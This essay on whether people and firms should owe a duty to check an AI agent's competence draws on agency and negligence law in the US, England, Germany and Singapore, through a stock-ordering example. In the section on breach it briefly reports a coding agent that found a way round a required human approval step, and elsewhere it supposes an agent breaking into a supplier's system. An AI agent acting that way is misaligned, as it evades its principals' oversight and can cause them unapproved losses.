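# Should people and firms have to check that an AI agent is competent before it acts for them?

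## What is being asked, and of whom

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or changing files, towards a goal someone gives it. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Lawyers use the same word for anyone who sends a human agent to do business, and courts have long held principals liable for carelessly choosing the employees and contractors who act for them. Whether a principal should owe similar care in choosing an AI agent is unsettled. Very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so lawyers mostly reason from older law.

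Suppose a small wholesale firm that sells food to shops and cafés lets an AI agent place its 2,000 stock orders a year. Some orders will be for the wrong product or the wrong quantity, such as 400 cases of yoghurt instead of 40. A wrong order costs the supplier $3,000 on average, because it ships the goods, takes them back and resells them for less, if it can resell them at all. No signed agreement between the two businesses covers that loss. Each percentage point on the agent's error rate therefore means 20 wrong orders a year and costs the supplier $60,000, although the supplier had no say in choosing the agent.

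Before it switched the agent on, the firm should probably have found out how often the agent gets a quantity wrong, what it does when a product is out of stock, how much it can spend before a person has to agree, and whether anyone can cancel an order in time. A competence check is the set of steps a principal takes to find out whether an agent can do a given task safely and what its limits are. It continues while the agent is in use, because a system provider can replace the model the agent runs on months after the firm tested the agent.

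Firms already use agents in roughly this way. In November 2026 GrubMarket introduced an agent that drafts food distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (2026). Amazon's marketplace for business software goes further, letting a company give an agent a budget to buy certain products with no human approval. The Amazon executive in charge regards the guardrails as the buyer's responsibility, Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*. Another executive in the same article expects agents to make more small, frequent purchases on their own, a category that includes stock orders, with a human always involved in deals of seven figures and up. Suppliers use agents too. At Unilever, five agents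 read, check and enter emailed and paper orders in about 90 seconds, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). Small firms are behind large ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Where use is heaviest, people cannot read everything the agents produce. At the AI developer Anthropic, hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August 2026, and even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read all their agents' output, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sells these agents and is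 hardly a typical workplace, but the finding suggests that a principal who plans to monitor an agent should first work out how many hours that takes.

### The chain behind one order

The wholesale example involves several parties between the AI model and the pallet of yoghurt. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts such parties by what each controls. It also lists suppliers of individual tools and of platforms for building agents, but five actors are enough for this example.

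| Actor | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the underlying AI model | The company behind the model | Its training data and its own safety tests, but little of how customers use the model | The model's training and built-in safeguards |
| System provider: builds a usable agent from a model and tools and supplies it to others | The company that sells the ordering agent | How the agent behaves in the provider's own tests, but not how far a customer relies on it | Tools, standing instructions, approval steps, access controls |
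| Deployer: a firm or professional that puts an agent to work for its own purposes | The wholesale firm | Its products, usual quantities and past orders | Which tasks the agent gets, its permissions and budget, who reviews its work |
| End user: an individual who gives an agent tasks, often for personal purposes | The stock clerk who instructs it each morning | The instructions and whatever the agent displays | The wording of a task, and approval when the agent asks for it |
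| Third party: someone affected who has no contract with the principal covering the harm | The supplier | The order that arrives | Very little, beyond querying an odd order |

A deployer can be a principal, and so can an end user who has an agent book a holiday or buy groceries. Parties closer to the deployer in the chain know more about the task but have less power to change the agent's basic behaviour. The developer could retrain the model but has never heard of the wholesale firm. The firm can see that 400 cases is absurd for a Tuesday in February, but it cannot retrain the model, and if it bought the agent off the shelf, it may not be able to adjust much else. It can still refuse the agent, restrict it, or have a person approve what it sends, and a duty to check would have to work through those powers.

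The chain also differs from ordinary employment in who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with the human agents of American agency law, where the relationship exists because both sides agree to it. Instructions to a human agent are always incomplete, so the law gives the agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. In the paper's example, a principal authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery and the agent spends $150. If that goes beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and faces no penalty, so one of the people or companies around it has to absorb whatever it overspends.

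### Three ways the firm can end up paying

The first possibility is attribution, which means treating the agent's acts as those of its principal. If a court attributes the yoghurt order to the firm, the firm has made a contract for 400 cases and must either take and pay for them or pay damages for refusing. IMDA's working group thought existing law could "look through" an agent that follows its instructions to the person who gave them. Attribution becomes difficult when the agent departs from its instructions, because nobody at the firm then intended that particular order.

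The nearest court decision concerns simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades should be undone because the other side must have known of the mistake. The court examined the state of mind of the other side's programmer when he wrote the program, found no such knowledge, and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader, seeing what was happening, would have recognised a gross error. IMDA treats it as an open question whether the majority's test can apply to agents whose choices no programmer foresaw. The answer matters a great deal to the wholesale firm. A supplier's sales manager who reads "400" and suspects a slip may be unable to hold the firm to the order. If the supplier uses agents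 to read its orders, as Unilever does, there may be no person whose suspicions a court could examine. If the order does not bind the firm, the supplier has no contract to sue on and needs another legal basis for a claim.

Vicarious liability is liability, without fault, for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to them, as employers have for their employees. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It is not binding on courts. On its reasoning, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets it out, a firm cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system, because one can be vicariously liable only for a legal person who is liable in the first place, and an AI system is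 not a legal person. The firm can still be vicariously liable for its clerk's wrong, such as clicking past a warning that the order is ten times the usual size.

American writers are less sure that vicarious liability is ruled out. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) tentatively suggests that as agents become more autonomous and more like services than products, a negligence rule, possibly with vicarious liability, may suit them better. The paper assumes for its analysis that the principal has enough control to trigger vicarious liability. Its suggestion concerns how the law might treat agents that it does not yet recognise as persons.

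That leaves the firm's own negligence, meaning its failure to take reasonable care in choosing, setting up or watching the agent. Gabison and Xian distinguish this from vicarious liability. Negligent selection is the principal's own fault in choosing an agent it knew, or should have found out, was unfit for the task.

### What the supplier would have to prove

A claim in negligence has four main elements, which are much the same across common-law countries.

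The supplier must show that the firm owed it a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough, and whether there are policy reasons against a duty. IMDA's group applied this test to a harder case, in which a consumer's AI assistant breaks into a cloud company's servers to fetch a document. Members doubted that the assistant's provider had a close enough relationship with the victims, since a duty to them would almost be a duty to the whole world. The wholesale firm has a much closer relationship with its supplier, because it chose the supplier and sent it every order. But the supplier's loss is purely financial, and common-law courts find duties less readily for financial loss than for injury or property damage. A judge might also ask why the two businesses did not settle the matter in a contract.

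The next question is breach, meaning whether the firm fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable person in its position. A competence check is relevant here. The UKJT expects a careless user of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm. According to Whittaker's summary, it also expects that a professional may be negligent for using an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence or failing to test outputs. IMDA's group agreed that a deployer could fall short by putting an agent to the wrong use, but found it hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable. Adopting a safeguard also doesn't establish that it works. A wholesale firm that writes "ask me before spending over $5,000" into its agent's instructions does not yet know whether the agent will ask. One member of IMDA's group described a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval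 to release a fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the approval step.

The supplier may find causation hard to prove. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the breach. If the firm's breach was failing to check, the supplier has to show that a reasonable check would have found the fault and that the firm would then have acted on it. If the fault was too rare to appear in any sensible trial, the supplier would have lost its $3,000 anyway. English law relaxes the test in limited circumstances, where several parties' breaches of duty each contributed to a single harm and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. Evidence may also be hard to get, because the supplier sees only an order for 400 cases, and finding out whether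 the clerk's wording, the provider's settings or the model produced it may cost more than the yoghurt. It should be easier to find out what the firm did before switching the agent on, because that information comes from the firm's own records and staff rather than from inside a model.

Finally, the loss must be of a foreseeable type, though the exact way it came about generally need not be foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but it did foresee that trading could lose money. Wasted goods are about the most foreseeable result of letting software order goods, so the supplier should find this element easy to prove. It would be harder to prove if the agent, finding a product sold out, broke into the supplier's stock system and exposed other customers' details. Some members of the group thought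 that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so even unexpected behaviour is foreseeable. That is too broad as a legal test unless someone can name the kind of harm in advance.

A competence check bears directly only on the negligence claim, which is that the firm itself took too little care. A firm that tested its agent for a month and kept careful notes still owes the price if the order binds it as a contract. It is also still liable if the clerk was careless, however well it chose the software. Checking can, however, reduce what the firm pays in these two cases, because it may lead to fewer wrong orders or better terms. IMDA mentions a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week, and which could bargain for a right to reverse any purchase within that week. A firm is more likely to ask for such a term if it has seen its agent make mistakes.

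### Who might be entitled to a check

Writers on the subject often speak of a duty to check without saying to whom the principal would owe it. The supplier is the most exposed of those who might be owed the duty. It did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. It also generally cannot enforce the system provider's promises to the firm, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can rely on it, so its protection has to come from the general law.

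A client or an employer is in a different position. Suppose a purchasing consultant runs the agent on the wholesale firm's behalf. The consultant owes the firm reasonable skill and care, usually under a contract, and the two can agree in writing what testing the consultant will do. The firm's own purchasing manager has similar obligations to the firm. The UKJT warns that professionals could also be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. A consultant who checks the agent for so long that the client never gets the benefit could therefore be liable too.

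A principal may also have a self-interested reason to check. Nobody strictly owes a duty to themselves, but under the rule of contributory negligence, a court can reduce the damages of a person whose carelessness contributed to their own loss. Suppose the 400 cases spoil in the wholesale firm's own cold store and the firm sues the system provider. The provider will reply that the firm never tested the agent or ignored its warnings, and a court that agrees may cut the award. It is doubtful how far this rule gives a principal reason to check. The UKJT's example, as Mishcon de Reya relays it, is a driver who follows an AI's route despite *knowing* that it leads through significant hazards which another route would avoid. A firm that never looked, or a consumer who would not have known what to look for, lacks that knowledge. IMDA's group proposed measuring a consumer's care by what a "reasonable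 non-technical user" would do, but doubted that anyone could expect such a user to watch a general-purpose agent all the time.

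## How the law makes people vet human agents and contractors

Courts worked out what a careful principal should find out about a human agent long before anyone could delegate work to software. In the United States, lawyers usually start from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute drafts and courts may adopt or ignore. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal liable for harm to a third party caused by the principal's own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". A textbook on Open Casebook lists this as one of several ways a principal can be liable for an agent's wrong.

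Section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers independent contractors, who do a job for the principal but largely decide how to do it. It makes a principal liable for physical harm to third persons that results from its "failure to exercise reasonable care to employ a competent and careful contractor" (quoted in *Alonzo v. Menholt*, Minnesota Supreme Court, 2024). The rule applies when the work risks physical harm unless it is done skilfully and carefully, or when the contractor is hired to perform a duty that the principal owes to third persons.

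Neither section fits the yoghurt order well. Section 411 would not cover the supplier's $3,000 loss because it is not physical harm, although the section might cover carelessly choosing a forklift driver. Section 7.05 is not limited to physical harm, but it concerns agents, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as a person who consents to act for the principal. Section 213 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, from 1958, is broader. It makes a principal liable for negligence in employing an "improper person or instrumentalities" in work that risks harm to others. Software is more plausibly an instrumentality than a person, although the drafters cannot have had AI agents in mind.

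Employers are already vicariously liable for what their employees do on the job. Negligent selection therefore matters mainly when that liability doesn't apply, either because an employee did something well outside the job or because the wrongdoer is an independent contractor, for whom the principal is generally not liable. The Minnesota lawyer Aaron Hall explains that negligent hiring concerns what the employer knew or should have learned before the employee started, while separate claims for negligent retention and negligent supervision cover what happens later. If a system provider replaces the model inside a firm's ordering agent, the closest human comparison is probably retention.

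### What a claimant has to prove

In October 2018, Alberto Lopez was near the end of an all-night shift hauling sugar beets in Minnesota when he crossed the centre line and hit Pedro Alonzo's truck, seriously injuring Alonzo. Lopez had a suspended licence, several convictions for driving while impaired and recent speeding offences. He worked for Braaten Farms, a contractor that hauled beets for Menholt Farms. Braaten Farms had never interviewed him or checked his driving record, though its owner had once seen his licence. Menholt Farms never asked how Braaten Farms chose its drivers. Alonzo sued Menholt Farms for carelessly choosing Braaten Farms.

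A claimant in Alonzo's position has to show that the contractor was unfit for the work. A competent and careful contractor has the knowledge, skill and experience the job needs, according to a comment to section 411 that the law firm Nochumson quotes. In the case the firm discusses, a judge found a landlord liable to tenants after a fire because the landlord had not taken reasonable care to hire a roofer competent to work with torches and propane tanks.

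A principal is liable only if it knew that the agent or contractor was unfit, or could have found out through a reasonable investigation. The judges in *Alonzo* disagreed about how far down the chain that investigation should reach. The trial judge thought Lopez's record was "one step too far removed", since Menholt Farms had chosen a farm and not a driver. A judge on the intermediate appeal court thought a jury could find that Braaten Farms was careless in hiring drivers and that Menholt Farms should have known it. The Minnesota Supreme Court recognised negligent selection of a contractor as a claim, as most states already do, but split evenly on whether Alonzo's evidence should have gone to a jury, so his defeat in the lower courts stood. A firm that buys an ordering agent is in a similar position to Menholt Farms, because it chooses a system provider and the provider chooses the model.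 The firm's inquiry would end with the provider on the trial judge's approach, but on the appeal judge's approach the firm might have to ask how the provider tests the models it uses.

The claimant must also show that the harm came from the same unfitness that should have stopped the principal from hiring the agent or contractor. If a principal carelessly hires a contractor that lacks skill or proper equipment but has always been attentive, the principal is liable for harm caused by the lack of skill or equipment, but not for harm caused by a moment's inattention. This requirement could have been a serious obstacle for Alonzo. The police report did not record alcohol or drugs and listed Lopez's speed as "unknown", and Lopez was at the end of a night shift, so his driving record may have had little to do with the crash. Similarly, suppose the wholesale firm ignored reports that its agent chooses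 poor substitutes when a product is out of stock, and the agent then misread 40 as 400. The firm chose the agent carelessly, but the supplier's loss came from a different fault.

The rule does not protect everyone. In an Illinois case about a contractor that dismantled railway bridges, there was enough evidence of careless selection for a trial, but the injured man worked for the subcontractor. Esposito reports in *A Court's Silence Broken* that he lost because the state's Supreme Court decided that section 411 does not treat such a worker as a "third person".

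### How the inquiry grows with the job

How much a principal has to find out depends on what could go wrong. The leading Minnesota case on employees is *Ponticas v. KMS Investments* (1983). In 1978 Skyline Builders, which managed an apartment complex, hired Dennis Graffice as resident manager and gave him a passkey to all 198 flats. Less than six weeks after he started, he raped a tenant, Stephanie Ponticas, at knifepoint. He was on parole at the time, after convictions in Colorado for armed robbery and burglary. A jury found Skyline and the owner of the complex negligent in hiring him, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

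Skyline's property manager had interviewed Graffice, run a credit check, and contacted a car wash where he had worked and the owner of a building where he had been a caretaker. But Graffice's application form contained several warning signs. He had answered a question about criminal convictions with "traffic tickets". He had left the army early and had almost no work history for the five years after that. His two references, listed without telephone numbers, turned out to be his mother and sister, and nobody at Skyline contacted them. When the couple whom Skyline had first chosen withdrew, it gave Graffice and his wife 20 minutes to accept the job and made no further inquiries.

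The court held that how thoroughly an employer must investigate an applicant depends on how severe a risk an incompetent employee would pose to others. Slight care might be enough when hiring a yardman or a production-line worker, but an employer must make a real inquiry into the reliability of someone who will hold a key to people's homes. The court refused to make criminal-record checks compulsory, even for jobs that involve regular contact with the public. An employer with an adequate basis for thinking an applicant fit does not have to check for convictions. The court faulted Skyline because it had little basis for trusting Graffice and several reasons to ask more.

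The state crime bureau could not lawfully have given Skyline Graffice's record in 1978, and a private search firm might have missed his Colorado convictions because he had not mentioned living there. The corrections department would have disclosed them. The court thought a genuine attempt to check would have counted considerably in Skyline's favour even if it had found nothing. Few claimants can expect such clear evidence on causation from both the principal and the agent. The property manager testified that she would not have hired Graffice had she known his record, and Graffice testified that he would have withdrawn if Skyline had asked him to sign a release for it.

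Under the comments to section 411, a principal need not inquire into a contractor's competence for jobs that an average person could do and that pose little physical danger. It may assume that a contractor with a good reputation is competent, without verifying the reputation, unless it actually knows otherwise. For highly dangerous work that takes unusual skill, the principal may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. In *Alonzo* the appeal judges disagreed about how to classify driving a heavy truck on a public road. The majority thought it needed no special skill or training, while their colleague thought a jury could find it dangerous unless done with skill and care.

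Ordering stock takes ordinary competence and puts nobody in physical danger, so if courts applied the comment by analogy, a wholesale firm could give the job to a reputable human buying agent without further inquiry. It is less clear whether the firm could do the same with software. The comment relies on the fair assumption that most adults can do ordinary tasks adequately and will notice an absurd result. A principal has weaker grounds for assuming that an AI agent that writes good emails will also notice that 400 cases is absurd.

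### Lending a dangerous thing

Negligent entrustment is a related claim against someone who hands a thing to a person likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a friend who is drunk or has never learned to drive. Even if the car works properly, the lender is at fault for ignoring what they knew, or had reason to know, about the driver.

In law an AI agent is a thing, so it corresponds to the car. The claim would then suit a firm that gives a powerful agent, with access to the firm's bank account, to a clerk who has no idea how to limit what it spends. It would not apply if the clerk were perfectly careful and the agent unreliable, because the problem would then be the agent and not its user. A court would have to treat software as a user in its own right before the bank account could be the car and the agent the drunk friend, though that comparison describes what worries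 people about AI agents rather well. Even then, the classic American rule concerns physical harm, so a supplier with only a financial loss would need more than that rule.

### The broker and the trucking company

The US Supreme Court dealt with careless selection in May 2026, in a case about someone who hired a contractor but never controlled its work. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules Freight Brokers Face State Negligent Hiring Claims* reports that a truck struck Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer on an Illinois highway in December 2017. According to the Court's decision, *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), Montgomery had stopped at the side of the road when Yosniel Varela-Mojena, who was carrying plastic pots for the trucking company Caribe Transport II, veered off course and hit him. Montgomery lost a leg and suffered other permanent injuries.

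C.H. Robinson, a freight broker, had arranged the shipment. Brokers match businesses that have goods to move with trucking companies, or carriers, and keep the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. Montgomery sued the driver, the carrier, Caribe, and the broker. He alleged that Caribe had only a "conditional" safety rating from the federal trucking regulator when C.H. Robinson hired it, and that the regulator had found problems with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its vehicle maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that the broker therefore knew or should have known that hiring Caribe was reasonably likely to lead to crashes.

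The Court did not have to decide whether that was true. The question before it was whether a federal statute pre-empted, or displaced, state law. A 1994 statute that deregulated trucking prevents states from enforcing laws related to carriers' prices, routes or services, and Congress extended it to brokers a year later. But the statute preserves states' authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Two federal appeals courts, including the one that heard Montgomery's case, had held that this exception does not cover negligent-hiring claims against brokers, and two others had held that it does.

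All nine justices decided that it does. In her opinion, Justice Barrett read "with respect to" in its ordinary sense of "concerning", and found that a duty to take care in choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. She cited section 411 for the duty. C.H. Robinson had pointed out that, for trips within a single state, the statute bars state regulation of brokers but contains no safety exception. Barrett conceded that the reason for the difference was not obvious, but thought it "[b]etter to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether C.H. Robinson was careless, and claims like Montgomery's may now proceed.

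Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the result but called the case close, and wrote separately about what the ruling should mean for brokers. He accepted that carriers are best placed to monitor their own trucks and drivers, and that brokers may not often be in a good position to judge which carriers are safer. But brokers sometimes learn that a carrier is unsafe, and federal law requires little more of them than choosing a registered carrier. Kavanaugh did not expect courts to hold brokers liable routinely. He thought a broker that acts reasonably and uses reputable carriers should be able to defend itself, and quoted a concession by Montgomery's lawyer that a broker will be safe if it is "asking the hard questions of the carrier". He also thought the rules on causation should protect brokers from excessive liability. But he warned that litigation and insurance cost money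 even when brokers win, and that consumers will bear part of that cost.

The freight broker is probably the closest human example to a firm that buys an AI agent. It chooses among many carriers, cannot see inside their operations and has no control over the truck once it leaves. But a broker can look up a carrier's official safety rating, and any scheme for certifying AI agents would have to provide something similar. Without a rating, the broker would have to assess the carrier itself, and it would be harder to argue that the broker should have known the carrier was unsafe.

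### English law and the competent contractor

English courts start from the same general rule, that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The Court of Appeal restated it in 2026 in *Stephanus Bernardus Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited & Anor*. The claimant sued a pub company over the conduct of door staff supplied by a security contractor. According to CMS's *Vicarious liability and independent contractors*, he had already won a judgment against the contractor, but it was worthless because the contractor had gone into liquidation with no effective insurance. His vicarious liability claim against the pub company failed.

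*Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust and Others*, a 2002 Court of Appeal case, also involved an uninsured contractor. A hospital held a fundraising fair with a "splat wall", onto which people launch themselves from a small trampoline. The hospital's fundraising manager found the contractor in the telephone book and paid it an extra £100 so that its staff would run the wall and the contractor's insurance would cover it. A visitor was hurt because the contractor had assembled the equipment badly. The contractor's insurance had expired four days earlier. The visitor settled with the contractor for £5,000 and sued the hospital for the difference between that sum and what an insured contractor would have paid her.

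The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires occupiers of premises to take reasonable care for visitors' safety. When a contractor's faulty building or repair work injures a visitor, the Act excuses the occupier if it acted reasonably in using a contractor and took reasonable steps to make sure the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. The splat wall was not building work, so the Lord Chief Justice applied this provision only by analogy. He stressed that the hospital owed its duty throughout, and that its dealings with the contractor were relevant to whether it had met that duty. The court concluded that the hospital had done enough.

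The next year, the Court of Appeal found a cricket club liable for an accident at its ground. The club had let contractors put on a fireworks display, and a tube exploded while one of their helpers was loading gunpowder into it. The Law Gazette's *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* reports that the club was liable because it had not made sure that the contractors had public liability insurance. In 2004 the same court took a narrower view in *Naylor (T/A Mainstreet) v Payling*, in which a door attendant injured a nightclub customer. The club owner had to assess whether the contractor was competent, and it was enough, barring exceptional circumstances, that the contractor used doormen licensed by the local authority. The owner did not also have to check insurance, because keeping order at the door was not a non-delegable duty, which is one whose holder stays liable even after carefully handing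 the work to someone else.

The fireworks and nightclub decisions are hard to reconcile, though the danger of gunpowder is a good reason to ask more questions. *Naylor* suggests that a principal can largely rely on a public licence instead of testing competence itself. The insurance argument matters to anyone dealing with an AI agent, because the agent cannot buy a policy. If English courts required principals to ask who would pay for an accident, a principal using an AI agent would have to ask the system provider.

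### When a check sets the principal free

German law instead treats careful selection as a defence. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, a person who uses someone else to perform a task is liable for damage that the other unlawfully causes in performing it (English translation in LawEuro 2021). The principal is not liable if they took reasonable care in selecting that person and, where the task calls for it, in supervising them and providing equipment, or if the damage would have happened despite such care. *Vicarious Liability* (Max-EuP 2012), an encyclopedia entry, traces the rule to the nineteenth-century principle that nobody should be liable without fault. German law presumes that the principal chose or supervised badly unless the principal proves otherwise.

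The difference is easiest to see when nobody can prove anything about the vetting, perhaps because the firm kept no records.

| Who caused the harm | Result if there is no evidence about vetting | Effect of a careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting within the job, US or England | Principal pays | None on vicarious liability |
| Independent contractor, US or England | Principal generally does not pay | Defeats a claim of careless selection |
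| Worker under the principal's direction, German § 831 | Principal pays | Frees the principal |

Under the American and English rules on contractors, the injured person has to prove that the principal failed to check the contractor or checked carelessly. Under section 831, the principal is liable unless it proves that it checked carefully. Section 831 concerns the use of another person, so it does not directly cover software, but a legislature that wanted a duty to check AI agents would have to choose between these two approaches. If it copied the German one, the yoghurt supplier would not need to obtain the wholesale firm's records, because the firm would have to produce them or pay. The firm would then have a strong reason to keep good records of its testing, but perhaps a weaker reason to make sure the testing was good.

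German experience gives some grounds for that worry. In *BGHZ 4, 1* (1951), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered a case in which an estate manager had sent a sixteen-year-old labourer to transport petrol by horse and cart. The horse bolted and badly injured someone. A lower court had held the estate owner liable for failing to see that the boy got proper instructions. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, reasoning that the owner of a large enterprise cannot select and supervise everybody in it. He needed to prove only that he had carefully chosen and supervised the manager, though he could still be liable on a separate basis if he had organised supervision badly across the estate.

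Critics had objected that this favours large employers, who can put a manager between themselves and the worker, though the manager has no money to pay the victim. The court acknowledged the criticism but considered itself bound by the wording of the Code. Klappert (2025), in *Respondeat superior und Unternehmensdeliktsrecht*, argues that the courts' attempts to close the gaps either fail or succeed only by stretching legal doctrine, and proposes replacing section 831 with strict liability for employers. A company that runs its AI agents through several layers of managers and suppliers could use the 1951 reasoning much as the estate owner did.

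### Whether liability improves vetting

The case for all these rules assumes that people vet more carefully when they may have to pay for a bad choice. The judges in the American cases predicted this but did not measure it. Kavanaugh adopted an argument from Ohio and 28 other states that brokers who can be liable for ignoring poor safety records have a strong incentive to use safe carriers. After the ruling, *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, presented reasonable vetting as one way for brokers to limit their liability. That is evidence of what lawyers tell their clients, but the advice may or may not change which carriers get the work.

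In *Alonzo* the Minnesota Supreme Court made almost the opposite prediction. Business groups had warned of cost, delay and unfair pressure to settle lawsuits. The court replied that many firms which regularly use contractors already screen them, so the claim would add few burdens, if any. Both predictions can hold for different firms, but they are in tension for any one firm. If a firm already vets well, liability will not improve its vetting much, and if liability does make it vet better, the extra care will cost something. Skyline Builders falls between these cases. Its application form asked about convictions and it normally contacted references, but it skipped the references when it was in a hurry. The threat of liability might at least have made it follow its own procedure.

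Liability may also lead employers to reject anyone who looks risky, whether or not that person is dangerous. Justice Scott, dissenting in *Ponticas*, expected the decision to startle employers who worked with rehabilitation programmes and make them hesitate to hire people with criminal records, although a job greatly improves a former prisoner's chances of returning to ordinary life. Partly because the majority shared this concern, it declined to require record checks. Scott offered no figures, and neither opinion establishes how large the effect is.

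The moral side of this objection does not apply to AI agents, because nobody owes them a second chance, but the commercial side may. A principal who worries about defending its choice in court has a reason to buy from the best-known provider, even if a newer agent makes fewer mistakes on the task. Choosing a famous name is easier to justify to a judge than relying on a month of the firm's own test results.

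## The case for a duty of reasonable checking

Before a wholesale firm switches on an ordering agent, people at the firm decide which task to hand over, which agent to use, and what the agent may do without asking. They can make any of these decisions carelessly, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the firm gives its stock orders to an agent built to write marketing emails, there may be nothing wrong with the agent, but the firm has chosen badly, like someone who uses a small car to tow a large caravan. The case for a duty of reasonable checking rests mainly on the firm's own choices, because a firm can choose carelessly even if the law treats an AI agent as a mere tool.

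The UKJT reasons similarly in its legal statement on AI harms. In one of its examples, described in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty of care whether they read a scan with AI or with the naked eye. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains a related California statute, under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. Without such a rule, a principal might do better by knowing less. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a warning that if liability depends on how much control a principal has over an agent, operators could escape it by not controlling their AI. Under a duty to check, a principal can be liable for failing to control the agent.

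The duty would also make a principal bear some of the cost of a bad choice. In the wholesale example, each percentage point in the error rate costs the supplier $60,000 a year. Suppose a month's trial would cost the firm $5,000 in staff time and lead it to have a person approve unusually large orders, which cuts the error rate from 3% to 2%. The trial is clearly worth running for the two businesses combined, but the firm has little reason to pay for it if the supplier bears the whole loss. The firm has more reason to do so if a court would make it pay for the wrong orders that a reasonable trial would have prevented.

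In return, a firm that has taken reasonable care is not liable in negligence for the errors that remain, which puts it in a better legal position than a competitor that tested nothing. The supplier may be less satisfied, because at an error rate of 2% it still loses $120,000 a year and the duty gives it no claim for that money.

The duty would require more checking when the risk is greater, as it does with human agents. With an AI agent, the principal largely controls that risk. An agent that drafts orders for a clerk to send is closer to the yardman in *Ponticas*, while one that can spend the firm's money without approval is closer to the resident manager with a passkey. A small firm that cannot afford much testing could therefore meet the duty by giving the agent fewer powers, although somebody would then have to spend time approving its work.

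### What the UK statement expects of users and professionals

The statement, which the UKJT published on 7 July 2026, does not bind courts, but judges may well pay attention to it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the UKJT's claim that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The UKJT's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is also Master of the Rolls, the senior judge responsible for civil justice in England and Wales. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), Vos argued that commercial parties will choose legal systems that are clear about who is liable for AI harms. The UKJT promotes English law, so it has some interest in finding that English law already has the answers.

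The UKJT expects careless users of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm, but it thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman infers that liability in negligence is more likely to fall on deployers and the companies that build applications, unless their contracts move it elsewhere. When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the UKJT considers it "highly likely" that its developer, its deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT as saying that much will depend on the AI's limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely it was or should have been supervised. A firm that never looked for its agent's limitations will struggle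 to show that it supervised the agent properly.

English courts judge professionals by what a reasonable body of their profession would have done, and will probably look at expert evidence, guidance such as the surveyors' standard, and how the professional selected and tested the model. Using an AI system for client work without proper due diligence is likely to be a breach of duty, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. Failing to oversee its outputs is also likely to be a breach. According to Legal Futures, the UKJT expects professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works, and to make sure "that there has been sufficient testing" for the task. This wording does not require professionals to do all the testing themselves, so the purchasing consultant from the wholesale example might be able to rely on another food distributor's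 trial of the same agent, if that distributor sold similar products in similar quantities.

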